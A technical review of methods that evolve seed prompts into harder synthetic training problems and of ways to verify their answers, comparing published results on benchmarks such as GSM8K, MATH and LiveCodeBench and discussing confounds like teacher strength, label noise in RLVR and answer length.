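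The paper shows how the methods rewrote the same seed, a request to expand $(x-2)(x+2)(x^2+4)$. The hand-written rules added a request to explain the significance of the result. Auto Evol-Instruct replaced numbers with letters, which made the algebra longer, but by the third round it had also defined a quantity $c$ that isn't in the expression. Tag-Evol, with one tag, specified that $x$ is a positive integer, which doesn't change the expansion. With five tags, it turned a different seed, a request to reverse a string, into a longer list of operations, including calculating the position of the third character. More tags clearly make a task longer and less similar to neighbouring tasks, but they don't guarantee that it takes more thought to solve.

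The team compared the methods with one model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, as the evolver and the teacher throughout. These are averages over tests of conversation, instruction following, mathematics and code:

| Student | Seeds | Hand-written rules | Auto Evol-Instruct | Tag-Evol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 33.9 | 40.0 | 41.4 | 43.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.6 | 47.4 | 48.0 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.0 | 59.0 | 60.4 | 61.7 |

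The comparison is somewhat unfair to Auto Evol-Instruct. The method is meant to develop a new prompt for each dataset, but the team used the prompt from step 12 of the GSM8K run, which refers to variables and constants, for every subject.

Hand-written rules that had raised the older student models' scores by about six points did not improve Qwen2.5's, even with three times as much data as the seed set. Wang and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5 had already learned what the seed data could teach, so fine-tuning mostly changed how it answered. If so, rules that worked in 2023 can stop working because the student models have improved.

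### Does the evolver need to be a strong model?

Early results suggested that using a stronger model to evolve the prompts produces a better student. In *WizardCoder*, a 15-billion-parameter student scored 62.2% on HumanEval with GPT-4 as the evolver, 59.8% with GPT-3.5 and 55.5% with an open model, CodeLlama. In *WizardMath*, replacing GPT-4 with Llama-3-70B lowered the GSM8K score from 82.8 to 76.7. But the stronger models may also have written better answers in these comparisons, which alone could explain the differences.

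Hui, Zhao and colleagues (2024) removed this problem in *Smaller Language Models Are Better Instruction Evolvers* by having Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct answer all the prompts. The only difference was the evolver, which was either the 8-billion or the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. They trained six student models on each of the two resulting datasets and tested them on instruction following, two mathematics benchmarks and two coding benchmarks. The small evolver's prompts led to the better score in 25 of the 30 comparisons, counting the instruction-following test once. For example, Llama-3.1-8B as the student scored 67.1 on GSM8K with the small evolver's prompts and 64.2 with the large one's. A pair of Qwen2 evolvers showed a similar pattern.

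Hui and colleagues attribute this to the larger model's overconfidence. It is better at following instructions, so when it rewrites a prompt it puts more probability on its first choice for each word, which makes its rewrites more alike. They measured lower probabilities for the 8B model's top choices, which fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since the two models differ in many other ways.

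The small evolver could also rewrite instructions too aggressively. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct rated nearly 70% of the evolver's third-round rewrites of the Alpaca instructions "very hard", and student models trained on that round's data got worse at following instructions and writing code. Some of those prompts may have been confusing as well as difficult.

Wang and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 72 billion parameters, again keeping the teacher fixed. On GSM8K, the hand-written rules worked better with the small evolver than with the large one (68.3 against 66.1). Tag-Evol scored almost the same with either (69.2 and 69.3), and Auto Evol-Instruct scored slightly higher with the large one (68.6 against 68.1). Their explanation is that rewriting a prompt to a given rule takes little ability, while inventing the rule takes more. Hui and colleagues, however, found the small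 evolver better for Auto Evol-Instruct too. A developer with a good teacher can probably save money on the evolver, at least for SFT. None of these experiments used RLVR, in which a wrong reference answer would reward the wrong attempts.

### Revising the whole procedure as it runs

Auto Evol-Instruct stops revising its prompt before the main run begins. This is a limitation when each round starts from the problems of the last one, because a technique that made the first problems harder may not make the tenth generation any harder. *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement for Frontier Reasoning Data Synthesis* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called task–harness co-evolution, which keeps revising throughout the run and revises much more than one prompt.

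A harness is everything around the models that turns a seed into a finished problem. The paper defines it as

$$H = (\mathcal{L}, P, W, \rho_V, \rho_R)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is a library of skills, $P$ the prompts for each role, $W$ the workflow, and $\rho_V$ and $\rho_R$ the points at which the workflow calls for verification and revision. Each skill is a reusable way to construct a harder problem, with notes on the ability it tests, its expected effect on difficulty and any useful tools. A model called the Director picks skills and decides when to extend, revise or verify a problem. DeepSeek-V4-Pro does the directing, extending and revising, and it verifies together with Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6. The weights of the models never change, and neither do the criteria for a valid problem.

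The harness changes on two schedules, the first of which runs during generation. Whenever the generating model fails to solve an unfinished problem, a meta-agent (a model that improves the harness) checks why. If the problem is valid and the failure came from weak reasoning, the meta-agent turns the weakness into a new skill, which is available immediately for the remaining problems. If the problem or its reference answer was wrong, the problem goes back for repair.

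The second schedule runs after each batch. The meta-agent studies the logs and proposes a new version of the harness, possibly with different prompts, a different workflow or fewer skills. The proposed harness and the current one then each generate a further round from the same 150 problems, 50 each from mathematics, coding and science. A fixed solver attempts each new problem four times. The new harness replaces the current one only if it meets three conditions:

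- At least as large a share of its problems is valid.
- The solver's average accuracy is strictly lower.
- Its cost is at most $\min\{1 + 1.5(r_D - 1),\ 1.5\}$ times the current cost, where $r_D$ is the solver's accuracy on the current harness's problems divided by its accuracy on the new ones.

If accuracy falls from 60% to 50%, $r_D$ is 1.2 and the new harness may cost up to 30% more. The allowed increase reaches its limit of 50% once accuracy falls by a quarter, for instance from 60% to 45%. The meta-agent gets three tries per batch. If all three fail, the current harness stays, including any skills it gained during generation.

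This rule limits cost better than it guards against chance, because it counts any drop in accuracy, however small. If three proposals were all as good as the current harness and met the other two conditions, there would be a 3 in 4 chance that at least one scored lower, since each of the four harnesses is equally likely to score lowest. Some accepted revisions may therefore be no better than the harness they replaced.

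### From 100% to 54.8%

Zhang and colleagues evolved 150 seeds for fourteen rounds, again with 50 per subject. If a rewrite failed, the previous version stayed in the set. The solver, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, solved every seed on every attempt, but by round 14 its average accuracy had fallen to 54.8% (50.0% in mathematics, 58.5% in coding and 56.0% in science).

A separate test on 50 seeds shows how much each schedule contributed. The figures are the solver's accuracy, so lower means harder.

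| Harness | Round 4 | Round 8 | Round 10 | Round 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 87.0 | 70.5 | 72.5 | 73.5 |
| Updated during generation only | 86.0 | 70.0 | 64.5 | 67.0 |
| Updated after batches only | 85.5 | 68.5 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Both | 84.0 | 65.5 | 57.0 | 50.0 |

For the first eight rounds, most of the increase in difficulty came from feeding problems back into an unchanged harness. After that, the fixed harness stopped producing harder problems, while the one with both kinds of update continued to do so. The final gap of 23.5 points is too large to be noise in the solver's attempts, but each row is one run, so the smaller gaps are less certain. The final harness also produced harder problems from new material. Starting from 50 unused mathematics seeds, with no further updates, it lowered accuracy to 52.0% in ten rounds, compared with 70.0% for the original harness.

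These numbers are an imperfect measure of difficulty. DeepSeek-V4-Pro both wrote and attempted the problems, and the meta-agent built skills from the model's failures, so the problems may target that model's weaknesses. The paper doesn't test an independent solver on them. It also doesn't report what share of the new problems were valid, and a wrong reference answer that passed verification would lower accuracy just as a hard problem does. An average near 50% can also include many problems that give GRPO no signal.

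### What the problems did in training

A better test is whether a model learns from the problems. Zhang and colleagues used GRPO to train a small reasoning model, Qwen3.5-4B Thinking, on 10,000 examples from their own pipeline and, in separate runs, on 10,000 from each of five existing datasets. OpenMathInstruct-2, MetaMath and IQC contain mathematics problems, OpenCodeReasoning contains programming tasks, and WildSci contains science questions. IQC comes from an earlier method that also reuses the problems it generates as seeds. The first two benchmarks in the table test competition mathematics, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and SciBench tests university-level science.

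| Training data | APEX Shortlist | HMMT 2025 | LiveCodeBench | SciBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.4 | 73.5 | 55.8 | 71.8 | 58.4 |
| OpenMathInstruct-2 | 33.6 | 75.4 | 52.6 | 70.9 | 58.1 |
| MetaMath | 29.3 | 68.1 | 52.2 | 68.4 | 54.5 |
| OpenCodeReasoning | 27.5 | 70.8 | 58.7 | 71.6 | 57.2 |
| WildSci | 28.2 | 70.0 | 53.6 | 70.6 | 55.6 |
| IQC | 34.4 | 75.0 | 55.2 | 73.5 | 59.5 |
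| Task–harness co-evolution | 36.4 | 78.3 | 59.2 | 76.9 | 62.7 |

Training on one subject often lowered scores in another. OpenMathInstruct-2 raised both mathematics scores but lowered programming by 3.2 points. OpenCodeReasoning raised programming by 2.9 points but lowered the mathematics scores by 4.9 and 2.7. MetaMath and WildSci lowered scores even in their own subjects, so they were evidently poor training material for this student, and their losses elsewhere are weak evidence about the effect of sticking to one subject. IQC was the exception among the mathematics sets, as it raised science by 1.7 points and barely changed programming.

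The data from task–harness co-evolution improved all four benchmark scores by 3.4 to 5.1 points. This isn't evidence of transfer between subjects, because the pipeline generates problems in mathematics, coding and science, the same subjects that the benchmarks test. The paper doesn't give the mix of subjects in these 10,000 examples. An SFT experiment with a 35-billion-parameter student doesn't show transfer between subjects either. The student trained on 10,000 mathematics examples and 2,000 coding examples, and improved on three mathematics tests and one programming test.

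In a third experiment, SFT on 10,000 mathematics examples raised Qwen3.8-27B from 56.3% to 62.5% on APEX, a set of very hard competition problems. Zhang and colleagues call this result competitive with selected frontier models, but Qwen3.8-27B was already ahead of GPT-5.4 (54.2%) before the training. Their table lists DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 61.5% in one row and its "Max" setting at 28.1% in another without explaining the gap, so the ranking of models is hard to trust.

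The training results don't show that revising the harness helped, either. Much weaker models wrote the MetaMath problems in 2023 and the IQC problems in 2024, so problems from a fixed harness running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro might have beaten them too. Testing this would require training one student on problems from the fixed harness and another on the same amount of text from the evolved one, which Zhang and colleagues list as future work.

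## How does an evolved problem get an answer that can be trusted?

Rewriting a problem usually changes its answer, so it is easy to end up with wrong reference answers, which can make evolved problems look harder than they are. For example, if Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, she sells 72 altogether. If the rewritten problem says "a third" instead of "half", the answer is 64. In an automatic pipeline, a language model has to work out the new answer, and it is more likely to get it wrong when the rewritten problem is harder. The answers are therefore least reliable for the hard problems that developers want most.

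Errors also build up when each round starts from the problems of the last one. Suppose that each round spoils 10% of the problems that were still sound, for example by adding a contradiction, and that nothing repairs them later. After four rounds, the sound share is

$$0.9^4 \approx 0.66$$

Zhang and colleagues ran fourteen rounds with task–harness co-evolution, after which the figure would be 23%. Their real figure should be much better because their pipeline checks problems along the way, but without checks a modest error rate soon ruins much of the set.

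### How often rewritten problems go wrong

In *How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation*, Patel, Reddy and Bahdanau (2025) adapted Evol-Instruct to GSM8K problems. They checked 100 of the results by hand and found errors in 34, such as ambiguous wording or an incorrect answer. They had also discarded many of the problems that a model could already solve. This kind of filter tends to keep problems with wrong answers, because even a perfect solver would fail them, so 34% may overstate the error rate of the rewriting.

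Adding constraints seems especially risky in mathematics. It can leave the calculation unchanged, as in the example of the crackers eaten blindfolded, or it can make the problem impossible. In *AceMath*, a report on Nvidia's mathematics models, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o-mini to evolve prompts and found that some "add constraints" rewrites were unsolvable or too hard for the model that answered them. They dropped this operation, along with prompts of more than 300 words. In all, they removed about 500,000 prompts and kept a million.

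To test the decision, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model and averaged its scores on seven benchmarks. It scored 62.53 with no synthetic prompts, 64.19 with the million selected prompts, and 62.95 when the 500,000 rejected prompts were added back. The rejected prompts cancelled about three quarters of the gain. Some were overlong and others had added constraints, so the result doesn't show how much damage the constraints did on their own.

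The clearest evidence that answers get worse with difficulty comes from benchmark problems reworded so that models can't rely on having memorised them. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RePro*, checked two rewording methods on MATH, which sorts its problems into five difficulty levels. About 90% of the reworded problems had correct answers at Levels 1 and 2, but only 75–80% did at Levels 4 and 5. The share of clearly stated problems barely changed with level, so the decline was mostly in the answers. Evolved problems could well have a higher error rate, because evolution deliberately raises difficulty while these methods try to keep it the same.

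### Why a wrong answer does more harm in RLVR

Under SFT, a wrong answer is one bad example among many. The student trains on the whole solution, and much of the reasoning may be valid even if the final number is wrong. Liu and colleagues found little benefit from removing doubtful answers before SFT. Fine-tuning on 800,000 answers that two models agreed on gave an average score of 63.55, while using all 2.3 million answers gave 63.59. A mixture of 1.6 million did best, at 64.19. The filtered set was also much smaller, so a loss of variety may have hidden some benefit from its cleaner answers.

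Under RLVR, the reference answer determines which of the model's attempts training will encourage. Suppose the correct answer is 64 but the reference answer is 72. In a group of eight attempts, five reach 64, one reaches 72 and two reach other numbers. Only the attempt that reached 72 gets a reward. The GRPO formula gives that attempt an advantage of +2.65 and each of the five correct attempts −0.38. Training then makes the mistake more likely and the correct reasoning less likely. This can happen again each time the problem comes up, with more attempts now reaching 72.

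This happens only if the model sometimes produces the wrong answer given in the label. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call such labels active. A label that no attempt matches is inactive. Every reward is then zero, and the problem only wastes compute. In SFT, by contrast, the student learns from every wrong answer it is given. The argument that wrong labels harm RLVR more than SFT therefore depends on active labels, and none of these studies trains one model both ways on the same errors to measure the difference.

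Selecting difficult problems raises the share of wrong labels, including those that the model's answers sometimes match. Suppose that 10% of the labels are wrong, and that a developer keeps only problems with a pass rate below 50%. Nearly all the mislabelled problems will fall below that threshold. If 30% of the correctly labelled problems do too, about 27% of the remaining problems will have wrong labels. Dropping problems with a pass rate of zero removes the wrong labels that the model never matches, but leaves those it sometimes matches.

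Researchers disagree about how much wrong answers in the training data harm a model. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-examined earlier reports that models learn almost as well from wrong answers as from right ones, and found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were correct. After removing these, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on wrong answers only, and it scored 8.5 to 10 points lower than with clean data. When it was allowed several attempts per problem, its score was up to 6.1 points lower than before training. With 10% wrong answers, the loss was 1.5 points.

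*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports more tolerance of wrong labels. It replaced correct labels with the model's most frequent wrong answer, which guarantees that the wrong labels are active. Across seven pairings of model and subject, results mostly stayed close to those from clean data until more than 30% of the labels were wrong, though some pairings were much less robust. At low error rates, both studies find a small loss. But the gains from evolved prompts are often small too, so a loss of one or two points can cancel them.

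### Agreement, calculation and proof

The simplest check is to solve a problem several times and keep it only if the answers agree. This works well when the solvers make different mistakes. Suppose two models each solve 80% of the problems, their errors are independent, and when both are wrong, their answers match one time in ten. More than 99% of the answers they agree on will be correct. Now suppose 10% of the problems contain a trap that leads both models to the same wrong answer, while each model's overall accuracy is still 80%. About 12% of the agreed answers will then be wrong, and further attempts by the same models won't reveal these errors.

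Keeping only the problems on which solvers agree also removes hard problems, because solvers tend to differ on those. Liu and colleagues generated two answers with GPT-4o-mini and one with a stronger mathematics model for each of 2.3 million problems, and all three answers agreed for only about a third of them.

Yang and colleagues use agreement to repair labels during training instead of filtering them beforehand. When the model's most common answer to a problem has been gaining ground and has stayed the same over time, it replaces the given label. They tested this on 800 problems, half of which had labels that the model would almost never produce. The average on six mathematics benchmarks was 36.1 without the repair and 44.9 with it. The method relies on the model usually being right when it becomes more confident. (Some self-generated curricula depend on such votes entirely, since their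 problems have no other answer key.)

Computing answers with a program avoids some of these shared mistakes. VarBench, one of the rewriting methods that Zhou and colleagues tested, turns the numbers in a problem into variables and has a program compute the answer for each new set of values. Its answers were correct for 95% of the GSM8K problems and 87% of the MATH problems, better than the methods that rely on a language model for the answer. But it could handle only 59% of MATH, and a program based on a misreading of the problem will still give a wrong answer. *Code2Math* (2026), in which agents run code while they evolve mathematics problems, still lists subtle mathematical errors among its main risks, along with difficulty that comes only from artificial complexity.

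A stricter method is to require a formal proof. In RePro, a model translates each rewritten problem into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Another model writes a proof, and the problem is kept only if Lean accepts the proof and the proof contains the answer to the question asked. The proof guarantees the answer to the Lean version, but a language model still has to judge whether that version matches the English. Zhou and colleagues require three positive judgments in a row, and found no errors in the problems that passed.

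Formal proof also loses mostly hard problems. RePro produced a verified rewrite for 88% of the GSM8K problems and 59% of the MATH problems, with lower rates at higher difficulty levels, and for very few problems of AIME difficulty. These figures come from a prover with only 8 billion parameters. Stronger provers kept more problems in the same pipeline, so the rates should rise as provers improve. Proof only works for problems that someone can state in Lean, which excludes most questions about a chart or a photograph.

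### Writing the solution before the problem

All these checks start with a finished problem and look for its answer. An alternative is to start with a solution and write a problem to fit it, so the answer exists from the beginning.

CHASE, a method from Patel and colleagues, builds longer arithmetic word problems from solved ones. It might start with a problem in which Jack ends up with 4 pens. A model then writes a continuation in which Jill has three times as many pens as Jack has now, and the new question is how many Jill has. The answer is 12. The combined problem leaves out the 4, so the solver must work it out first. Repeating the step gives problems with two to eight parts.

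Before the parts are joined, two other models receive only the new step, with the 4 given, and both must reach 12. Each step is about as hard as an ordinary GSM8K problem, which these models solve reliably, though the full chain may be too hard for them. GPT-4o-mini, which generated the problems, solved only 48.4% of the final set, partly because Patel and colleagues had removed about three quarters of the problems it could solve. They did not check every remaining problem by hand and expect some errors. The method makes problems harder only by chaining more easy steps together.

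*BenchEvolver* (2026) applies the same principle to programming, where it can change how a task is solved as well as the length of the solution. Each task has a statement, a reference program and a set of hidden tests. The evolver first rewrites the program so that the old algorithm no longer suffices, perhaps because the task now needs a different data structure. It then writes a statement for the new program and runs the program to get the expected outputs.

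The outputs are certain to match the program, but the statement may describe something else. To find out, the pipeline compares three sources on the example inputs:

- the reference program;
- a slow but simple program that a model writes from the statement alone;
- a model's own prediction of the output, also from the statement alone.

If the reference program disagrees with the other two, it probably contains a bug or the statement describes a different task. If the simple program disagrees with the other two, the simple program is probably wrong. The pipeline attempts up to three repairs and rejects the task if they fail. It also runs the simple program on the hidden tests, except where that would take too long, so the largest tests may go unchecked. Those are often the tests that require the better algorithm.

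On 65 seeds from LiveCodeBench, the full pipeline, which writes the solution before the problem and keeps a memory of earlier failures, produced accepted tasks for 45 seeds. Anthropic's Claude Code judged 97.7% of those tasks valid. With the same evolver, a version that wrote the problem first produced accepted tasks for 29 seeds, and 79.3% of the tasks were judged valid. A version that wrote the solution first but had no memory of earlier failures reached 86.2%. Feedback from past attempts therefore accounts for a good part of the improvement in validity.

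*BenchEvolver* also tests its tasks as training data. gpt-oss-20b evolved new problems from ones it already solved five times out of five, then trained on the new problems with GRPO. The scores below are pass rates at the best point in training, averaged over two runs.

| Training problems | LiveCodeBench v6 Hard | LiveCodeBench-Pro Easy | Tasks from another evolver |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0 | 64.6 | 30.5 |
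| 880 seeds | 45.1 | 70.8 | 33.7 |
| 586 evolved | 47.6 | 71.8 | 38.2 |
| Both | 48.7 | 72.9 | 37.3 |

Training on the evolved problems gave better results than training on the seeds, even though there were fewer evolved problems. However, the test sets have only 80, 96 and 35 problems, and choosing the best point by test score inflates the scores in every row except the first. The comparison also leaves out training on problem-first tasks, so it doesn't show how much the more reliable answers contributed.

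### Trying to refute each answer

Solution-first methods need a solution that a program or a chain of small steps can express, and questions about images often lack one. In *VeriEvol*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) evolve questions about diagrams, charts and other images, and try to disprove each answer before using it as a reward. The team, from Tsinghua University and Tencent, includes several of the creators of Evol-Instruct.

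The pipeline first sorts each seed by the type of problem, the form of the answer, the tools that might help and the visual evidence involved. This step, called routing, prevents the pipeline from applying a rewrite meant for geometry to a bar chart question. Routing could combine many kinds of image, skill and answer, but the team used 12 topics, such as text recognition, logical reasoning and medical imaging, with one hand-written prompt for each.

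Each prompt contains an operator, which specifies the skill to make more demanding, the part of the image that must remain necessary, the form of the answer and the mistakes to avoid. For a chart, the new question might compare rates of change in two series instead of asking for one value. Other operators reverse a problem, so that the solver must find the input that would give a visible result. The evolver writes several candidates, and the best ones go through five checks. A question must

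- rest on something visible in the image;
- be consistent with the image;
- be unanswerable from the text alone;
- be harder than the seed;
- differ from the questions already accepted.

In one example, the seed question shows the phases of the moon and asks in which phase the whole side facing the Earth is lit. The evolved question says the cycle lasts 29.5 days and asks for how long the moon is more lit than at first quarter but less lit than at full moon. The answer is half the cycle, or 14.75 days.

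The answer then goes through four stages:

1. **Solving.** A model answers the question twice, with different amounts of randomness. If the answers differ, it makes a third attempt.
2. **Refutation.** A verifier looks for evidence against the answer. It tries to eliminate options in multiple-choice questions, and substitutes numerical answers back into the problem to look for contradictions. It can also test the arithmetic in Python, and check quantities against the image by reading text, enlarging regions or measuring pixels.
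3. **Decision.** Another model call judges whether the objections are sound. A well-supported objection changes the answer, and a faulty one has no effect. If neither side is convincing, the question is out.
4. **Acceptance.** Fixed rules require a valid format, visual support, the verifier's approval, passing code checks and agreement among the solvers. One failure is enough for rejection.

If a question is used for reinforcement learning, a program must also be able to check its answer, and the student model must solve it in some of its attempts but not all.

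Asking a model to refute an answer is useful because a model asked to confirm it may repeat the reasoning behind it. But the solvers share one underlying model, so they can make the same mistakes. In a small audit, Li and colleagues found about 3 cases in 60 where every solver and the verifier misread the image in the same way. They suggest using different models for different roles.

One of the paper's own examples passed every stage even though the question probably doesn't have a single correct answer. The evolved question asks for the minimum number of labelled controls needed to get a focused, properly lit view through a microscope that starts switched off. The accepted answer is 5, which counts both focus knobs and the lever that adjusts the condenser, but someone who managed without the lever could defend 4.

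### What evolution and verification each added

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that accepts images, on 250,000 evolved examples. They then ran GRPO on three versions of the data, using the same starting model and settings for each. The benchmarks all test mathematics with images.

| Data for GRPO | MathVista | MathVision | MathVerse | DynaMath | We-Math | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
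| None (SFT only) | 76.6 | 39.8 | 67.0 | 30.9 | 59.3 | 54.73 |
| Original prompts | 77.0 | 41.5 | 69.0 | 30.5 | 58.2 | 55.24 |
| Evolved prompts | 78.1 | 45.4 | 69.7 | 32.1 | 60.0 | 57.06 |
| Evolved prompts, verified answers | 79.0 | 47.4 | 70.5 | 35.7 | 63.1 | 59.12 |

Evolved prompts added 1.82 points to the average, and verification added another 2.06. Reinforcement learning on the original prompts had gained only half a point over SFT. Each row is a single run, and the team treats differences of less than about a point on one benchmark as only suggestive. The gains appear on all five benchmarks, so chance is a less likely explanation for the averages.

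How much each of the two causes contributes is less certain. The verifier rejects questions as well as correcting answers, so the last two rows may also differ in their questions. The paper describes the overall comparison as using a fixed budget of 130,000 examples, but acknowledges that it has no test of the verifier with matched amounts of data. It also doesn't report how many wrong labels the verifier removed.

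There is some indirect evidence that the verifier finds errors. When the team used it to answer benchmark questions with Gemini 3.5 Flash, average accuracy rose from 80.9% to 85.4%. Voting among solvers helped most on visual problems, and running code helped most on olympiad problems with heavy calculation. The full procedure took 15 to 20 times as long as a single answer. That is slow for a chatbot but more reasonable for training data, since a developer runs it once per problem and can reuse the label in every later training run.

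The team also tracked the model's entropy during training, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next words. When entropy falls very low, the model's attempts at a problem become nearly identical, and GRPO has little left to compare. Entropy stayed at about 0.31 with evolved prompts, but with the original prompts it dropped early to about 0.22 and recovered only slowly. Li and colleagues explain that the model needs only a few routine solutions for easy questions, while harder ones keep it using several approaches.

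The rewards in the same two runs complicate this explanation. The model earned an average reward of about 0.43 on the evolved prompts and 0.35 on the originals, although the evolved prompts were supposed to be harder. The team takes this as a sign that the evolved prompts' difficulty was well suited to learning. But unreliable labels could also have lowered the reward on the original prompts, and the paper describes the seed answers as not reliable enough for reinforcement learning. If the run on the original prompts used those answers, some of the 1.82 points credited to evolved prompts came from better labels. Labels could also account for part of the entropy gap, since Zhu and Kang saw entropy fall by 9% when they trained on wrong answers.

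## Is it the added difficulty that helps?

Training on evolved problems usually works better than training on the seed problems, but the two sets differ in more than difficulty, as they did in *WizardMath*. A gain has at least five rival explanations, and each needs a different test.

| Rival explanation | Experiment that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| More examples | Train on equal numbers of evolved and unevolved problems |
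| A stronger teacher | Have the same model answer both sets |
| Longer answers | Match the sets for answer length |
| Better coverage of topics | Vary the topics while difficulty stays the same |
| Overlap with test problems | Remove near-copies of test problems, or test on an exam newer than the data and the models |

### Ten strategies, one setup

In *FLAMES*, Seegmiller, Mehta and colleagues (2025) addressed the first two explanations by comparing ten existing strategies for writing mathematics problems under nearly identical conditions. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote new problems from the GSM8K and MATH training problems, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote all the answers. Each strategy supplied 150,000 problems, except for two that could not produce that many distinct ones. They then fine-tuned the base model DeepSeek-Math-7B separately on each set.

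Two of the strategies make problems more complex. Suggester-Editor proposes changes that would add reasoning steps and then applies them, while IQC makes the original problem one part of a larger one. The team left out Evol-Instruct itself, but these two have the same purpose. Four other strategies produce more problems of the same kind, for instance by paraphrasing. Three rearrange existing problems, for example by giving the answer and asking for one of the original numbers. The last, question fine-tuning, trains a small model on the seed problems and then uses it to write new ones without a seed in the prompt.

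The team also added two strategies of its own. One works from a list of mathematical topics instead of seeds, and the other inserts irrelevant information into a problem. In the table below, GSMPlus consists of altered GSM8K questions, College Math of problems from university textbooks, and OlympiadBench of competition problems.

| Strategy | GSM8K | MATH | GSMPlus | College Math | OlympiadBench | Average |
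|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggester-Editor | 85.3 | 61.0 | 75.9 | 39.4 | 25.2 | 57.4 |
| IQC | 86.0 | 59.9 | 75.7 | 38.7 | 24.4 | 56.9 |
| More of the same kind (four) | 79.2–81.9 | 56.2–58.7 | 69.4–70.9 | 37.2–38.6 | 22.4–23.1 | 53.2–54.5 |
| Rearranged problems (three) | 80.5–83.2 | 55.8–57.9 | 69.6–71.7 | 37.9–40.0 | 19.9–23.7 | 52.7–54.9 |
| Question fine-tuning | 79.0 | 57.5 | 68.6 | 40.5 | 23.6 | 53.8 |
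| Topic list | 77.1 | 56.1 | 67.3 | 40.9 | 21.8 | 52.6 |
| Irrelevant information | 83.3 | 59.4 | 73.5 | 39.6 | 24.7 | 56.1 |

The two strategies that raise complexity beat the four that produce similar problems by about 3 points on average. The lead is largest on school mathematics, at nearly 5 points on GSM8K and 6 on GSMPlus. It is only about 2 points on OlympiadBench, where each score has a standard error of 1.7 points with 675 problems. If practice on harder problems mainly taught the model to solve harder problems, we would expect a larger lead on OlympiadBench than on school mathematics.

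The strategy that inserts irrelevant information doesn't make the mathematics harder, but its average of 56.1 is about two thirds of the way from the "same kind" strategies to the complexity-raising ones. Zeng and colleagues treated the problem about crackers eaten blindfolded as a failed rewrite, but this result suggests such a problem could still be useful for training. However, irrelevant details make a problem harder to read, so they could count as a kind of difficulty.

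Coverage of topics matters too. The two strategies that write problems without a seed did slightly better on university-level questions than the strategies that raise complexity, but worse on average. Question fine-tuning also used a different model to write its problems. An equal mix of Suggester-Editor and topic-list problems scored 41.6 on College Math, higher than either alone. But more sources don't always help. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) found in *OpenThoughts* that programming questions from the two best sources gave an average coding score of 27.3, compared with 20.8 for the same number of questions from sixteen sources. The extra sources were also worse, so quality may have mattered more than variety.

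Overlap with test problems probably doesn't explain the differences in *FLAMES*. The team removed any problem that contained 95% of the eight-word sequences in a GSM8K or MATH test problem. This filter catches copies but not reworded versions. But most strategies started from the same seeds, so a leak would also have helped the "same kind" strategies.

The teacher model, which writes the answers, matters more than the strategy for evolving the problems. Seegmiller and colleagues took Orca-Math, an existing set of 200,000 problems, and replaced its answers with ones from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The average score rose from 46.1 to 53.8, more than twice the gain from raising complexity. In another test, with 50,000 Suggester-Editor problems, a weaker teacher lowered the MATH score from 56.4 to 49.3, while a different evolver lowered it only to 54.9. (GSM8K scores rose slightly in both cases.)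 Anyone who compares evolved problems that have new answers with seed problems that have old ones can therefore easily mistake the teacher's contribution for the evolver's.

### More problems or more reliable answers?

Seegmiller and colleagues also tested whether removing problems with doubtful answers helps. The answer model solved each of 150,000 Suggester-Editor problems three times, and the team applied several filters. The scores below are averages of GSM8K and MATH.

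| Rule | Problems kept | Score | Score with 45,000 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three answers agree | 45,000 | 69.7 | 69.7 |
| At least two agree | 90,000 | 72.0 | 69.1 |
| Keep all, use the first answer | 150,000 | 73.0 | 69.6 |
| Keep all, use the majority answer if there is one | 150,000 | 73.7 | 69.8 |

Training on all the problems scored 3 to 4 points higher than training on only the 45,000 most reliable ones. When every set was cut to 45,000 problems, the filtering rules gave almost the same result. Like other agreement checks, the strictest rule probably removed mostly hard problems, which could have cancelled the benefit of its cleaner answers. Filters can also reject valid problems. When the team asked a model to remove unsolvable problems from the human-written MATH test set, it rejected 30% of the set.

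Guha and colleagues found no benefit from filtering answers either. Both results are about SFT, where a solution with a wrong final answer can still teach sound steps, so they don't contradict the need for correct labels in RLVR. RLVR can also work with fewer problems, because the model generates new attempts at each one. *BenchEvolver* improved a model with 586 problems. For a set like this one, it would be reasonable to use all 150,000 problems for SFT and only the 45,000 for RLVR, if the student still fails some of the 45,000.

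### Hard problems have long answers

*FLAMES* lacks an important control for solution length. Harder problems need longer solutions, and the student may benefit from the length rather than the difficulty. Researchers raised this objection to Evol-Instruct early on, and Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2023) were among the first to test it, in *Tree-Instruct*. They had GPT-4 turn an instruction into a tree of its main ideas, add 3, 6 or 10 nouns or verbs, turn the tree back into a sentence, and answer the new instruction. They then trained LLaMA 2 models and had GPT-4 compare the models' answers with those of text-davinci-003.

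| Training data | Total tokens | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 Alpaca instructions | 186,000 | 46.0% |
| 4,000 Alpaca instructions | 757,000 | 55.9% |
| 1,000 evolved with a *WizardLM* prompt | 557,000 | 64.2% |
| 1,000 with 6 additions | 547,000 | 66.4% |
| 1,000 with 10 additions | 609,000 | 72.7% |

Training on a thousand complex instructions worked better than training on four thousand simple ones, even though the simple set had 24% more text. The total amount of text therefore can't explain the result, but the length of each answer might. The complex examples averaged 607 tokens, including the instruction, while the simple ones averaged 186. A model trained on long answers will write long answers, and Wu and Aji's experiment showed that GPT-4 rates long answers higher.

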